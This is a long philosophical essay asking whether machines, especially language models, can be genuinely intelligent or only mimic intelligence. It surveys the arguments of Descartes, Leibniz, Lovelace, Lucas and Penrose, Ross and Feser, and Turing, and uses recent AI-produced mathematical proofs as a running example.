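# Can machines be genuinely intelligent, or do they only mimic intelligence?

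## What the dispute is about

Philosophers of mind have long asked whether a machine can be intelligent or can only act as if it were. René Descartes raised the question in 1637 and answered that no machine could reason. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, raised it again in 1950, when the world had about half a dozen universal computers, according to *Philosophy of AI* (2025). Today the argument is mostly about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some people hold the mimicry view, that a machine only imitates intelligence and has none of its own. Their opponents hold that a system with the right organisation is intelligent whatever it is made of.

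Both sides use "machine" to mean something people build rather than grow. Without that restriction, the question would already be settled, because biology treats animals, including humans, as machines of a kind, and nobody doubts that humans think. The answer matters because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* points out, moral and legal standing depend partly on inward states: only a rational individual can be a moral agent or suffer a harm such as betrayal.

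### One proof, two descriptions

On December 2, 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a proof that settles the invariant subspace problem, and credited it to an unreleased research version of its model Claude. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), from the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that in a space with finitely many dimensions, every complex linear transformation has an eigenvector, and the line through that eigenvector maps into itself. Such a line is called an invariant subspace, and mathematicians use it to break a transformation into simpler pieces. The open question was whether something similar always holds in infinitely many dimensions. The proof shows that it does not, by constructing an operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with well-behaved lengths and angles) whose only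 closed invariant subspaces are the trivial ones, the zero point and the whole space. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the formal version, which passed three proof checkers, programs that test every inference mechanically.

One can describe this as understanding or as imitation. On the first description, the model grasped what it takes for a subspace to be invariant, worked out what an operator would have to be like to leave none invariant, and built one. On the second, the model's training text presumably contained a great deal of operator theory, including older counterexamples for a wider class of spaces, and the model put pieces of that material together in the pattern of a proof without knowing what an operator was.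 The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes "artificial general cleverness" as a more honest label* reports that the mathematician calls a milder version of the second description "general cleverness", meaning the ability to solve complex problems by partly improvised methods, which may be random, rely on raw computing power or draw on training data, while strict testing weeds out the failures.

A machine's proof is the same, line for line, whether we describe the machine as intelligent or as mimicking intelligence. The dispute is about what other fact, if any, makes one description right and the other wrong. It might be whether the system could adapt the proof to a similar problem or find the flaw in a doctored version. It might be how the system arrived at the proof, whether by steps that tracked the properties of operators or by a lucky search through familiar phrases. Some philosophers would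 look for a connection between the symbols and what they stand for, others for a goal or an experience. There may also be no such fact, in which case the two descriptions differ only in tone. Philosophers have defended all of these answers.

For most of history, as De Toffoli and Duede observe in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, nobody could prove a new theorem without some grasp of the ideas that make it true. A proof was therefore excellent evidence that its author understood something, and the question of mimicry hardly arose for human mathematicians. But a program can check a formal proof even if nobody finds it intelligible. According to Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026), the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 runs to 17 million lines of code. If it is now possible to produce a proof without grasping the ideas behind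 it, inferring understanding from a proof requires a separate argument.

In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) distinguishes getting an answer from understanding why it is true. If an AI settled a question that has bothered him for years, he would be interested, but not satisfied until he saw what makes the answer true. He also reports that models write exposition in which each paragraph looks reasonable but the text as a whole makes no progress. This is weak evidence that models only imitate intelligence, since plenty of people who understand their subject explain it badly.

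### Five words that come apart

Performance is what a system outputs and how good those outputs are. Intelligence is the possession of thought or reason, which shows in handling new situations flexibly and appropriately. *Philosophy of AI* illustrates flexibility with animals at a window. A fly keeps bumping into the glass, a cobra tries to get round it, and a cat may remember the obstacle from last time and take another path. A chimpanzee might break the glass with a stone, and a human might look for the key. Intelligence in this sense is not a ranking of who is cleverer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of whether machines can think at all from whether they can reach the human level. The answer to the first could be yes even if the answer to the second is no.

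To understand something is to grasp what it means or why it holds well enough to use it correctly in new cases. Whether understanding takes more than that is part of the dispute. Agency is acting in pursuit of goals, and strong agency requires the goals to be the system's own. Consciousness is having experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red. Philosophers also use the term intentionality for the property a thought or word has of being about something, as the word "Paris" is about a city. The term has little to do with intending.

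A pocket calculator outperforms every human at arithmetic, but hardly anyone calls it intelligent, because it can't handle anything beyond its few operations. An octopus couldn't pass a written exam, but it can open jars and escape from tanks, and one can call it intelligent while leaving open what it feels. A singer who has learned a Finnish song by ear may be intelligent, conscious and pursuing a goal without understanding a word of the song. Understanding always has an object, so the question "Does the machine understand?" is incomplete until someone specifies what it is supposed to understand, such as a proof, the English language, or the person at the keyboard.

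Very simple systems can show a kind of agency without the other qualities in dispute. People say a thermostat tries to keep a room within set limits. If someone holds dry ice next to its sensor, it registers a temperature lower than the room's and wrongly switches on the furnace. The thermostat pursues a goal in a thin sense, but the goal belongs to the householder.

The link between thought and feeling is less settled. Descartes held that animals do not think and concluded that they do not feel. Aristotle held that the lower animals feel but do not think, and Christian tradition credits God and the angels with something like thought without bodily feeling. Anyone who argues that computers cannot think because they feel nothing must therefore also assume that only something with experiences can have thoughts about the world. Consciousness is relevant to the dispute over intelligence only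 when an argument relies on an assumption of this kind.

### Algorithms, programs and language models

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, such as the multiplication method taught in school, that anyone can carry out mechanically and that gives a result if completed. In 1936 Turing described an imaginary machine for executing such procedures. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite number of internal states. The current state and the symbol being read determine what the machine does next.

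A machine can add one to a binary number by following a few rules. It starts at the rightmost digit. If the digit is 1, it writes 0, moves one square left and checks again. If the square holds 0 or is blank, it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), the machine produces 1100 (twelve). The rules don't refer to numbers, and the same marks could stand for something else. The pattern 1010110, for instance, can represent the letter V, the number 86 or a shade of grey, depending on the convention people use. Much of the philosophical argument about computers starts from this observation.

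A program is an algorithm in a form that a machine can execute. Turing showed that one machine, the universal machine, can run any program given that program's description on its tape. Today's computers are physical versions of the universal machine. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute whatever any algorithm can. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of no serious counterexample to the thesis.

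"It only follows its program" is true of every computer, but it wrongly suggests that a programmer wrote down how modern AI should do its task. Engineers instead write a program that adjusts a neural network, a very large array of numbers, until the network does well on examples. The trained network can beat a grandmaster at chess or tell cats from dogs. It works by long sequences of matrix multiplications, and, as Nesterov stresses, nobody can look at the matrices and say what insight about chess they contain.

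A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, a common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The network turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through many layers, where each vector picks up information from the tokens before it. The vector for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. At the end, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next.

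Training compares these probabilities with the token that really did come next. For a text of T tokens x₁, …, x_T, the quantity to be made small is

L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

the average penalty for surprise. If the model gave the true next token a probability of 0.5, the penalty for that token is about 0.69; if it gave only 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. After each batch of text an optimisation procedure nudges the network's parameters, of which there are billions, in the direction that lowers L. The formula rewards good prediction and is silent on how the network achieves it. Keller and Eisenmann accordingly reject the argument that so simple an objective rules out anything worth calling cognition.

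Developers then fine-tune the network on examples of instructions and good responses, use human ratings to make preferred answers more likely, and train it to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, emphasises that this training changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge, rather than adding a separate filter.

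People seldom use the bare model. Its parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, and a single call to it yields only a probability distribution, from which other software picks a token. Developers build an agent by putting a loop around the model. The software treats some outputs as commands (search this database, run this code), carries them out and feeds the results back to the model as new text. It may also keep files and logs outside the model and insert the relevant parts when needed. Such a system can therefore have three kinds of memory: the trained parameters, the current text, and the stored files and logs.

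The tools connected to a language model make a large difference to its performance. Lin cites GeneGPT, a system that gave a language model access to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Anyone who claims that "the model" understands genomics, or does not, has to specify whether they mean the network alone or the network together with its databases.

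### What intelligence is, and how anyone could tell

What intelligence is and how one could tell whether a given system has it are separate questions. The first is metaphysical, and the second is epistemic, about evidence. A jeweller can use acid to identify gold without thinking that reacting to acid in a certain way is what makes something gold. Likewise, a conversation or an exam might be a good test of intelligence even if passing it isn't what makes a system intelligent.

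Behaviourism about intelligence holds that being intelligent is just having the right behavioural capacities, so enough testing would settle whether a machine is intelligent. If the inner process matters as well, behaviour is only evidence, and two systems could pass the same tests even though only one of them thought. *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a conversation between the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Melanie Mitchell on the CITP Blog, compares research on AI with research on people. Psychologists run experiments on behaviour and neuroscientists put probes in the brain, and AI researchers can do both to a network. The conversation also warns that a system that passes the bar exam may lack other abilities one would expect in a person who passed it.

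*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defends the view that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments, and that no single scale underlies this ability. If so, a very capable system may still fail at a task that looks obvious, and that failure alone does not show that it lacks general intelligence.

Lin would rather ask which tasks a model can reliably perform than whether it has a mind. He thinks current models have "functional understanding", the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but not the human, experiential kind. Focusing on tasks is sensible for someone deciding whether to deploy a system, but it doesn't settle the metaphysical question, because those who think machines only mimic intelligence can agree with their opponents about every task a model can perform.

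### Four positions

Some people think that certain current systems are intelligent. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, argues for this in his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). In an essay for Long Now, he objects to critics who would consider a model a mere imitation of an intelligent entity no matter what it did. Defending this position requires a sufficient condition for intelligence and evidence that some system meets it. The condition can come from behaviourism or from functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of its causal role, not its material. Downes (2026), commenting on the interviews in *What Does the 'I' in AI Really Mean?*, thinks human and machine intelligence are fundamentally the same. He complains that the experts who disagree, including the linguist Emily Bender, say that humans attach meaning to words but cannot explain how humans do it. The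 complaint is fair, but their inability to explain this is no reason to think that machines attach meaning to words too.

A more cautious view is that present systems are not intelligent but others could be. Tao's doubt that current tools can reach genuine general intelligence is close to this view. Its supporters have to say what is missing, and candidates include a body, learning that continues after training, and a stable inner state. Test results, studies of errors and probes of the network can all provide evidence for or against it. This view is also the most likely to become outdated, because a judgment about last year's systems may not hold for this year's.

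The philosopher John Searle argued that no digital computer is intelligent by virtue of its program alone. He called the opposing claim, that a suitably programmed computer literally understands, strong AI. Weak AI is the modest claim that computers are useful for simulating minds. Searle could accept that a computer performs perfectly on every test and still hold his view, because his argument is about whether manipulating symbols can amount to understanding. His position allows for other kinds of thinking machines, and even for a computer that thinks because of something beyond its program, such as its physical connections to the world.

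The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats strong AI as logically independent of computationalism, the thesis that all thought is computation. Some artificial computation could be thought even if human thought is not computation, so evidence that the brain does not work like a computer would not refute strong AI. And evidence that the brain does compute would not show that any artificial computer thinks.

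The broadest position is that no machine of any kind can be intelligent. If so, even an artificial brain, copied neuron by neuron in some other material, would have to lack thought. The weaknesses of language models and the limits of symbol manipulation are not enough to establish this. Defenders of the position must start from the idea that any machine is made of parts that push on one another according to rules, and show that reason cannot come from such parts.

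## Whether anything built from parts and rules can think

There are five well-known arguments that reason cannot come from parts that follow rules. Descartes argued that no arrangement of parts could cope with everything that reason can. The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued that parts pushing one another could never explain a perception or a thought. Ada Lovelace, who in the 1840s published a detailed account of a computer that existed only as a design, wrote that the machine could not originate anything. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose based their argument on a theorem of logic, and the philosophers James Ross and Edward Feser based theirs on the definiteness of mathematical thought. Descartes's argument is the easiest to check because it included two predictions.

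### Descartes's two tests

In *A Discourse on Method*, Descartes treated animal bodies as machines, much better made than the automata of his day because God had made them. He thought we could not tell a machine with the organs and outward shape of an ape from a real ape, but that a machine in human shape would give itself away in two ways. First, it might ask what we want when touched in one place and cry out in pain when touched in another, but it could not arrange words to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can. Second, although it might do many things as well as we do or better, it would fail at others, which would show that it acted from the arrangement of its organs and not from knowledge.

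1. Reason is a "universal instrument" that serves in every kind of situation.
2. A machine acts only through its organs, and each particular action needs its own arrangement of organs.
3. No machine could in practice contain enough arrangements for all the situations of life.
4. So every machine will fail somewhere that reason would succeed, and the failure will show that it has no reason.

Descartes called it "morally impossible" for a machine to have as many organs as it would need, which then meant impossible for practical purposes. He was predicting what machine builders would achieve, so evidence can count against his claim.

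Premise 2 was reasonable in 1637, when clockwork needed more wheels for each new kind of behaviour. But Turing (1950) pointed out that a universal computer can run any program, so engineers need not build a new machine for each new process. A follower of Descartes could answer that programs have taken the place of organs, since somebody still has to write one for each task. Turing thought the complaint that machines lack diversity of behaviour was only a complaint that they could not store much. Until shortly before he wrote, even a thousand digits had been a lot. He guessed that about 10⁹ binary digits would be enough for a machine to do well in the imitation game, his test of conversation. A language model with a billion 16-bit parameters, which is small by present standards, takes up sixteen times as much.

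Training weakens the premise further. A language model uses the same parameters to translate a letter, explain a joke and correct a program, and nobody designed a part for any of these jobs.

Language models now pass Descartes' first test, which required only that a machine's replies fit what someone has said, at the level of the least intelligent person. A chatbot's replies fit on almost any subject. The second test is harder to score because it covers "all the occurrences of life". These include frying an egg, calming a child and finding the keys, as well as the work a model can do on a computer. No single machine does all of that yet, and perhaps none ever will. But Descartes expected machines to fail because he thought they needed a separate organ for every action. They don't, so the remaining failures are weak evidence of a limit on all machines. Turing suspected that people who deny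 machines some ability are generalising from the machines they have seen, most of which are good for one narrow purpose. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

A machine could pass both tests and still lack reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Descartes meant his test to rule out machines that fail it, whereas Turing meant passing his to qualify a machine as intelligent. So someone who believes machines only mimic intelligence can accept that a chatbot converses well, but then needs another argument for that belief.

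The test is also too strict to rule out thought. Descartes used it to argue that animals have no reason at all, because magpies and parrots utter words without showing that they understand them, whereas people born deaf and mute invent their own signs. By that standard, a chimpanzee that breaks a window with a stone to get out is not thinking. Descartes also took animals' uneven abilities as proof that they lack reason. Some animals outdo us at certain tasks but show no skill at others, so he concluded that they act through the workings of their organs, just as a clock keeps better time than we do through its mechanism. Critics of AI sometimes argue in the same way when they infer from a model's silly mistakes that it has no intelligence. But people's abilities are uneven too, and we don't conclude that a grandmaster plays chess without thinking because he cooks badly.

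### Leibniz's mill

Leibniz made an argument against thinking machines that no machine could refute by performing well. In section 17 of his *Monadology* (1714), he asked the reader to imagine a machine built to think, sense and perceive, enlarged until one could walk into it as into a mill. A visitor would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing that explained a perception. Lodge (2014), in *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*, reads Leibniz as holding that thought depends on perception. On this reading, the argument applies to thought as well.

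1. The shapes, sizes and motions of a machine's parts account for every property the machine has.
2. Shapes, sizes and motions cannot account for perception or thought.
3. So no machine perceives or thinks.

Lodge traces the first premise to a principle that Leibniz already held in 1669, that we can derive the cause of each of a body's properties from its essence. Most of Leibniz's opponents accepted something similar, though John Locke allowed that God might have added a power of thinking to matter. Lodge also notes that the mill adds no premise to the argument and only illustrates vividly how little a mechanical explanation can draw on.

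The usual reply is that Leibniz infers something about the whole from what is true of the parts. A real mill grinds corn even though no single gear in it does. Similarly, a visitor inside an enlarged calculator would see switches opening and closing but never a sum, even though the calculator adds. If Leibniz meant only that the visitor would not see a perception among the parts, this reply defeats his argument.

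Leibniz probably meant a better argument. Someone who knows how the gears and stones of a flour mill fit together can work out that it will make flour. According to Leibniz, nobody could work out in the same way that a machine perceives. Lodge discusses the worry that this may only reflect our present ignorance. Leibniz himself wrote in 1702 that being unable to conceive of something does not prove it impossible, unless one can show where it conflicts with reason. The philosopher Margaret Wilson suggested such a conflict on his behalf, which is that a perceiver is a true unity while any machine divides into parts. Lodge finds no evidence in the texts that Leibniz had this kind of unity in mind.

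The second premise is more convincing for experience than for intelligence. A visitor who knew binary notation could stand inside the earlier Turing machine, which adds one to a binary number, watch its head move, and prove that the result is always the next number. The motions of the machine's parts explain why it gets sums right, though hardly anyone would call this thinking. Engineers have since explained far more elaborate abilities, such as checking a proof, in the same way. Whether enough of these abilities together amount to understanding is in dispute, but Leibniz gave no reason to think that such explanations must eventually fail. His argument still has some force for experience, because nobody has a comparable explanation of why a system feels pain or sees red.

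### Lovelace's objection

Charles Babbage designed his Analytical Engine in the 1830s. It would have been the first digital computer if he had built it, and it was to run on punched cards like those that controlled patterns in a loom. Ada Lovelace saw that such a machine could handle symbols of any kind as well as numbers, but she warned that it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. Later writers turned her remark about one design into an argument about all computers.

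1. A computer does only what its program makes it do.
2. So whatever is new in its output comes from the people who wrote the program.
3. An intelligent being must originate something itself.
4. So no computer is intelligent.

Turing first replied that Lovelace had described the evidence in front of her and had proved nothing about other machines. He added that the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have mimicked any digital machine that could originate something. He also doubted that people meet the standard in premise 3. He wrote that nobody can be certain their original work did not grow from a seed that teaching planted, or from following well-known general principles.

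One version of the objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he was hurried and careless in calculating what they would do. He expected critics to say that the surprise came from his own creative mental act and reflected no credit on the machine. He answered that finding something surprising takes such an act whether the source is a person, a book or a machine.

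Surprise is a poor sign of originality, though. Turing put a small program on the Manchester computer that nobody would call inventive, yet its replies were surprising. It answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to predict its next replies from its earlier ones.

Turing's better point was that people think machines cannot surprise us because they assume a mind presented with a fact immediately grasps everything that follows from it. The basic assumptions of arithmetic fit on a page, yet mathematicians have spent centuries finding out what they imply. So even if a computer only works out the consequences of what people put into it, those consequences may surprise everyone.

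In his main reply, Turing proposed programming a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult's. He pictured the child's brain as a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. The teacher would use rewards and punishments, along with instructions in some symbolic language. Turing had tried this with one machine and taught it a few things, but he thought his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He acknowledged that a learning machine might seem paradoxical, since its rules are supposed to determine everything it will ever do. He answered that the basic rules stay fixed while lesser rules change, and suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel. A teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside the pupil, so Turing thought it strange to say that such a machine could do only what we know how to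 order it to do.

Modern neural networks fit this description. The training procedure stays the same while the parameters change, and the engineers cannot tell from inspecting the trained network how it will answer. Premise 2 is therefore false if "the people who wrote the program" means programmers. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in 1961 that a programmer cannot take all the credit when a system reveals structures the programmer did not anticipate. An essay in The New Atlantis quotes Minsky but rejects this, arguing that software is a tool that preserves its makers' intelligence and has none of its own, and that a thinking being's replies must be original rather than derivative.

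A language model's makers would have to include the millions of people who wrote its training text, and they deserve some of the credit for what it produces. But none of them could have passed on a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem for Hilbert spaces, because the known counterexamples were all for other spaces. A critic can still say that the model only recombined what these people taught it, but must then explain how a mathematician who spent ten years with textbooks and teachers does something different, and Lovelace's remark doesn't help with that.

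### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of starting assumptions, called axioms, together with rules for deriving further statements, all exact enough that a program could check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that for any consistent formal system containing the natural numbers with addition and multiplication, there is a true statement of arithmetic that the system cannot prove. This result is called his first incompleteness theorem.

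Gödel found a way to code statements and proofs as numbers, so that a statement about numbers can also be about what S proves. He used this code to construct a statement G that amounts to "S does not prove G". If S proved G, it could also prove "S proves G", because S can check proofs by arithmetic. But "S proves G" is the negation of G, so S would be inconsistent. Therefore, if S is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true because that is what it states.

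Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued from this theorem that the mind is not a machine.

1. Any machine that produces truths of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system S, and the statements it can produce as true are those that S proves.
2. If S is consistent and contains simple arithmetic, the machine cannot produce the statement G for S.
3. A human mind can see that G is true.
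4. So the mind can do something that this machine cannot.
5. The same goes for any machine that anyone cares to specify, so the mind is not a machine.

Giving the machine G as an extra axiom makes it a new machine, and Gödel's method then yields a new statement that it cannot prove. Lucas also considered a machine that adds such statements automatically, without end. That machine still follows a finite rule, so it also corresponds to a formal system with a Gödel statement. He compared the dispute to a game in which the defender of mechanism first names a machine and Lucas then points to something it cannot do.

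Turing had answered a version of this argument eleven years earlier, using his own related theorem about questions that a given machine must answer wrongly or not at all. He replied that people had asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has no such limits. We often give wrong answers ourselves, so he did not think we should be too pleased when a machine does. And a person who finds a question that one machine can't answer correctly has not beaten all machines at once, since some other machine may be cleverer than the person.

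Lucas replied that this missed the point. He was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not whether minds are superior, and even one trivial difference would show that they are not the same. To defeat mechanism, he only had to beat the one machine his opponent offered as a model of the mind. This is a fair answer to Turing's last point but not to his first, because Lucas still has to show that a human can establish G where the machine cannot.

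Most critics attack premise 3. Gödel's theorem shows only that G is true if S is consistent. A machine can follow that reasoning as well as we can, and ordinary systems of arithmetic can prove the statement "if S is consistent, then G". To assert G outright, one must first know that S is consistent. According to Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So if a person's mathematical reasoning corresponded to some system S, the person could not prove by that reasoning that S was consistent, and could no more assert G outright than the machine could. Premise 3 therefore assumes that we can know our own consistency in a way that no machine can, and a defender of mechanism has no reason to grant this.

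Lucas knew the objection from the logician Hartley Rogers. He also reported the philosopher Hilary Putnam's suggestion that people may be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent formal system proves every statement, including G, so Gödel's theorem does not limit what it can prove. Lucas answered that people contradict themselves by mistake and withdraw something when they notice, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything at all. He also held that a mind can go outside a formal system to give informal reasons for believing itself consistent, and that we have to assume we are consistent to think at all.

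These answers show that people try to be consistent, not that they succeed. Lucas himself mentions that early set theory seemed like common sense until logicians derived a contradiction from it. Machines can withdraw mistakes too, since a programmer can make one that drops an assumption when it leads to a contradiction. Lucas thought that Gödel's theorem would also limit such a machine, but the theorem in its usual form applies to systems whose theorems a program can list without ever retracting any, and the settled opinions of a machine that can take back its answers need not form such a list. Language models are very different from the machines Lucas described. They sometimes contradict themselves, and nothing in Gödel's theorem stops one from writing down G and calling it true.

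Penrose defended a similar argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and gave a new version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that does not require anyone to verify the consistency of a complicated system from outside. Suppose a mathematician came to believe that a program F captured all of her mathematical reasoning. She trusts that reasoning to be sound, so she would conclude that F proves only truths. Now let F′ be F together with the belief that she is F and everything that follows from it. She would take F′ to be sound as well, and so would accept its Gödel statement, which F′ cannot prove. But F′ was supposed to contain everything she could conclude on the assumption that she is F. Penrose inferred that she is not F.

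The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the trouble comes from the mathematician's certainty that she is sound, whether or not she is a machine. Suppose she is certain that she is sound, meaning that everything she is certain of is true, and let D be the sentence "I am not certain of D". If she were certain of D, then D would be true, and she would not be certain of it. So she is not certain of D. But that is D itself, and she has just proved it from things she is certain of, so she is certain of D after all. This reasoning does not assume that she is a machine. If certainty about one's own soundness leads to a contradiction by itself, the contradiction in Penrose's argument is no evidence against her being a machine.

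The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains that a sound argument of this type would refute the view that a machine could have the same cognitive abilities as humans. It would not show that machines cannot think, because a machine might reason well about medicine, law and most of mathematics and still be unable to prove one peculiar statement about itself. Most people have never followed Gödel's proof, and we don't doubt that they are intelligent.

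### Plus and quus

Lucas pointed to something a machine cannot produce. Ross (1992) argued in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* that a machine does not even do the sums it appears to do.

1. Some thinking, such as adding, has one definite form, which settles the right answer for every possible case.
2. No physical process has one such form to the exclusion of all incompatible ones.
3. So thinking of this kind is not a purely physical process.
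4. Whatever a computer does is a purely physical process, so a computer never adds. It only simulates adding.

For the second premise, Ross borrowed an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, an invented operation called "quus." It gives the sum of two numbers if both are smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise.

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
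| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Imagine a calculator whose owner never enters a number above 56. Everything it has displayed fits plus and quus equally well. If the owner entered 68 and 57, a display of 125 would rule out quus. It would not rule out a similar operation that differs from addition starting at a million, or only for numbers so large that the calculator will wear out first. Ross describes an operation that differs from addition only after 10⁴⁰ years. However long the calculator runs, some operation other than addition will also fit its behaviour.

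Kripke drew the sceptical conclusion that there is no fact about which operation is being performed. Ross thought Kripke should have concluded that the machine performs neither, because adding excludes every rival operation and nothing in the machine excludes them. "The machine adds the way puppets walk", he wrote. By contrast, Ross held that when a person adds, what she is doing determines the correct answer even for numbers too long to write down and sums she would get wrong.

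An engineer would object that Ross looks too much at what the calculator displays and too little at how it works. An adding circuit goes column by column, combining two digits with any carry, writing a digit and carrying again. To compute quus, it would need an extra component that compares the inputs with 57, and anyone who opens the case can see that it has none. Ross anticipated this objection and held that some rival function will fit however precisely we describe the mechanism. But a limited set of observations always fits many hypotheses, and it doesn't follow that none of them is true. If the laws of nature determine what the calculator would have displayed for 68 and 57, its construction rules out quus even if nobody ever enters those numbers.

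Ross even accepted that a falling body satisfies some function incompatible with the law of falling bodies just as well as it satisfies the law itself. Most people would rather keep the law and give up the premise that led him to this conclusion.

However, a machine's mechanism does not settle which operation it is performing. A calculator with an eight-digit display cannot show the sum of 99,999,999 and 1. Its wiring is the same whether we describe it as adding and running out of room or as correctly performing an operation that gives an error at that point. We call the error a limitation because we know what people use calculators for, so the standard comes from us. This is Ross's best case. But people have limits too, since nobody lives long enough to add two trillion-digit numbers. Ross regards this as an accident that does not affect the form of a person's thought. A defender of machines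 can say the same about the size of a display, unless there is an independent reason to think that only people have the rule for addition definitely in mind.

So the argument depends heavily on premise 1, which one could deny by saying that people only simulate addition too. Ross thought this denial was self-defeating, because anyone who says that we never really add must have a definite idea of what adding is, and having that idea is already thinking in a definite form. He also argued that logic and pure mathematics would collapse without premise 1, because an inference is valid only if its form preserves truth in every case.

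This reply is less decisive than it looks, because Kripke's puzzle was originally about people. He asked what makes it true that someone who says "plus" means addition and not quus, and he could find no such fact in the person's behaviour or mind. If he was right, supposing that the mind is immaterial doesn't help, because nobody has explained how an immaterial state would settle the answers to infinitely many sums either. Ross argued that mathematics makes sense only if thought is definite. That is a reason to look for an explanation, but it does not show that the explanation must be non-physical.

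Philosophers still disagree over the argument. *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011) raises two objections to Ross and concludes that he did not show that thinking is immaterial. In *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (2013), Feser fills in steps that Ross left sketchy and answers several critics.

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, published on his own site in February, Feser (2026) defines intelligence as the connected abilities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He compares AI to stage magic. We know that Penn and Teller only simulate magic, however good the trick, because they use sleight of hand and not supernatural powers. Similarly, he argues, a computer responds only to the physical properties of its symbols and never to their meanings, so improving the program only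 makes it better at simulating intelligence.

Everyone agrees that sleight of hand is the wrong kind of method for magic, but people disagree about whether physical processing is the wrong kind of method for thinking. Nerve cells themselves respond to chemicals and voltages, not to the meaning of a sentence. Feser needs something like Ross's argument, or an argument about symbols and meaning, to show that his analogy with magic holds.

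### What about brains?

Like a machine, a brain consists of parts that act on one another according to physical laws, and people think. If an argument that machines cannot think applies equally to brains, then either something other than the brain does our thinking or one of the argument's premises is false.

As Ross said, his argument applies equally to brains, because no function among brain states is definite enough to be addition. Feser accepts this and holds that the human intellect is incorporeal and survives the death of the body, though it cannot do much on its own (Feser 2017). Leibniz's argument also applies to brains, because a visitor to an enlarged brain would find cells exchanging chemicals and nothing that obviously explains a perception. Leibniz accepted that result and located perception in a simple substance without parts.

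Descartes likewise concluded that the rational soul could not come from matter and that God must have created it separately. But his argument applies to brains only if they also need a separate organ for each action. If brains can be general-purpose mechanisms, he was wrong about what matter can do, and he gave no reason why other mechanisms could not be general-purpose too.

Lovelace's objection that machines cannot originate anything applies to brains only if "originate" is defined strictly. A brain has no programmer whose instructions it carries out. But if originating something means producing what cannot be explained by inheritance, education or physical law, then a brain that obeys physical law originates nothing.

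Penrose thinks that a computer could not, even in principle, reproduce everything the brain does, because he believes that brains use physical processes that no computation can imitate. On his view, engineers might still one day build a different kind of device that uses the same physics. Lucas similarly allowed that a sufficiently complex construction might begin to have a mind of its own, though he said that it would then no longer be a machine in his sense. So even if Lucas's argument is sound, it does not rule out building something that thinks.

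To conclude that machines cannot think, those who attribute thought to an immaterial soul must also assume that no machine could have one. Turing wrote that an all-powerful God could give a soul to an elephant, perhaps after giving it a better brain, and that building thinking machines would no more usurp God's power than having children does. A believer may answer that an artefact is the wrong kind of thing to receive a soul, but this claim about which bodies have souls does not follow from any of the five arguments.

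## The Turing test and the machine that looks up its answers

If no argument rules out thinking machines in advance, we need a way to tell whether a particular machine thinks. Turing proposed a test in 1950, in the same paper in which he answered Lovelace. The best-known objection to it comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that could carry on any conversation by looking up its replies in a list. Nobody could ever build this machine, and people still disagree about whether that matters to the objection.

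### The imitation game

Turing started from a party game. A man and a woman go into one room and an interrogator into another. The interrogator types questions to both and tries to work out which of them is the woman, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then imagined a machine in the man's place. In what people now call the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a human, so that the machine's looks and voice don't affect the judgment. The machine passes if judges can't reliably tell which is which.

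Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, and he offered the game as a replacement. He did not define thinking as success in the game. He treated passing as enough for thinking but not necessary, because he allowed that a machine might fail while doing something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. In a 1952 BBC discussion he said that whether a machine could pass was not the same question as whether machines think, but seemed near enough for his purposes.

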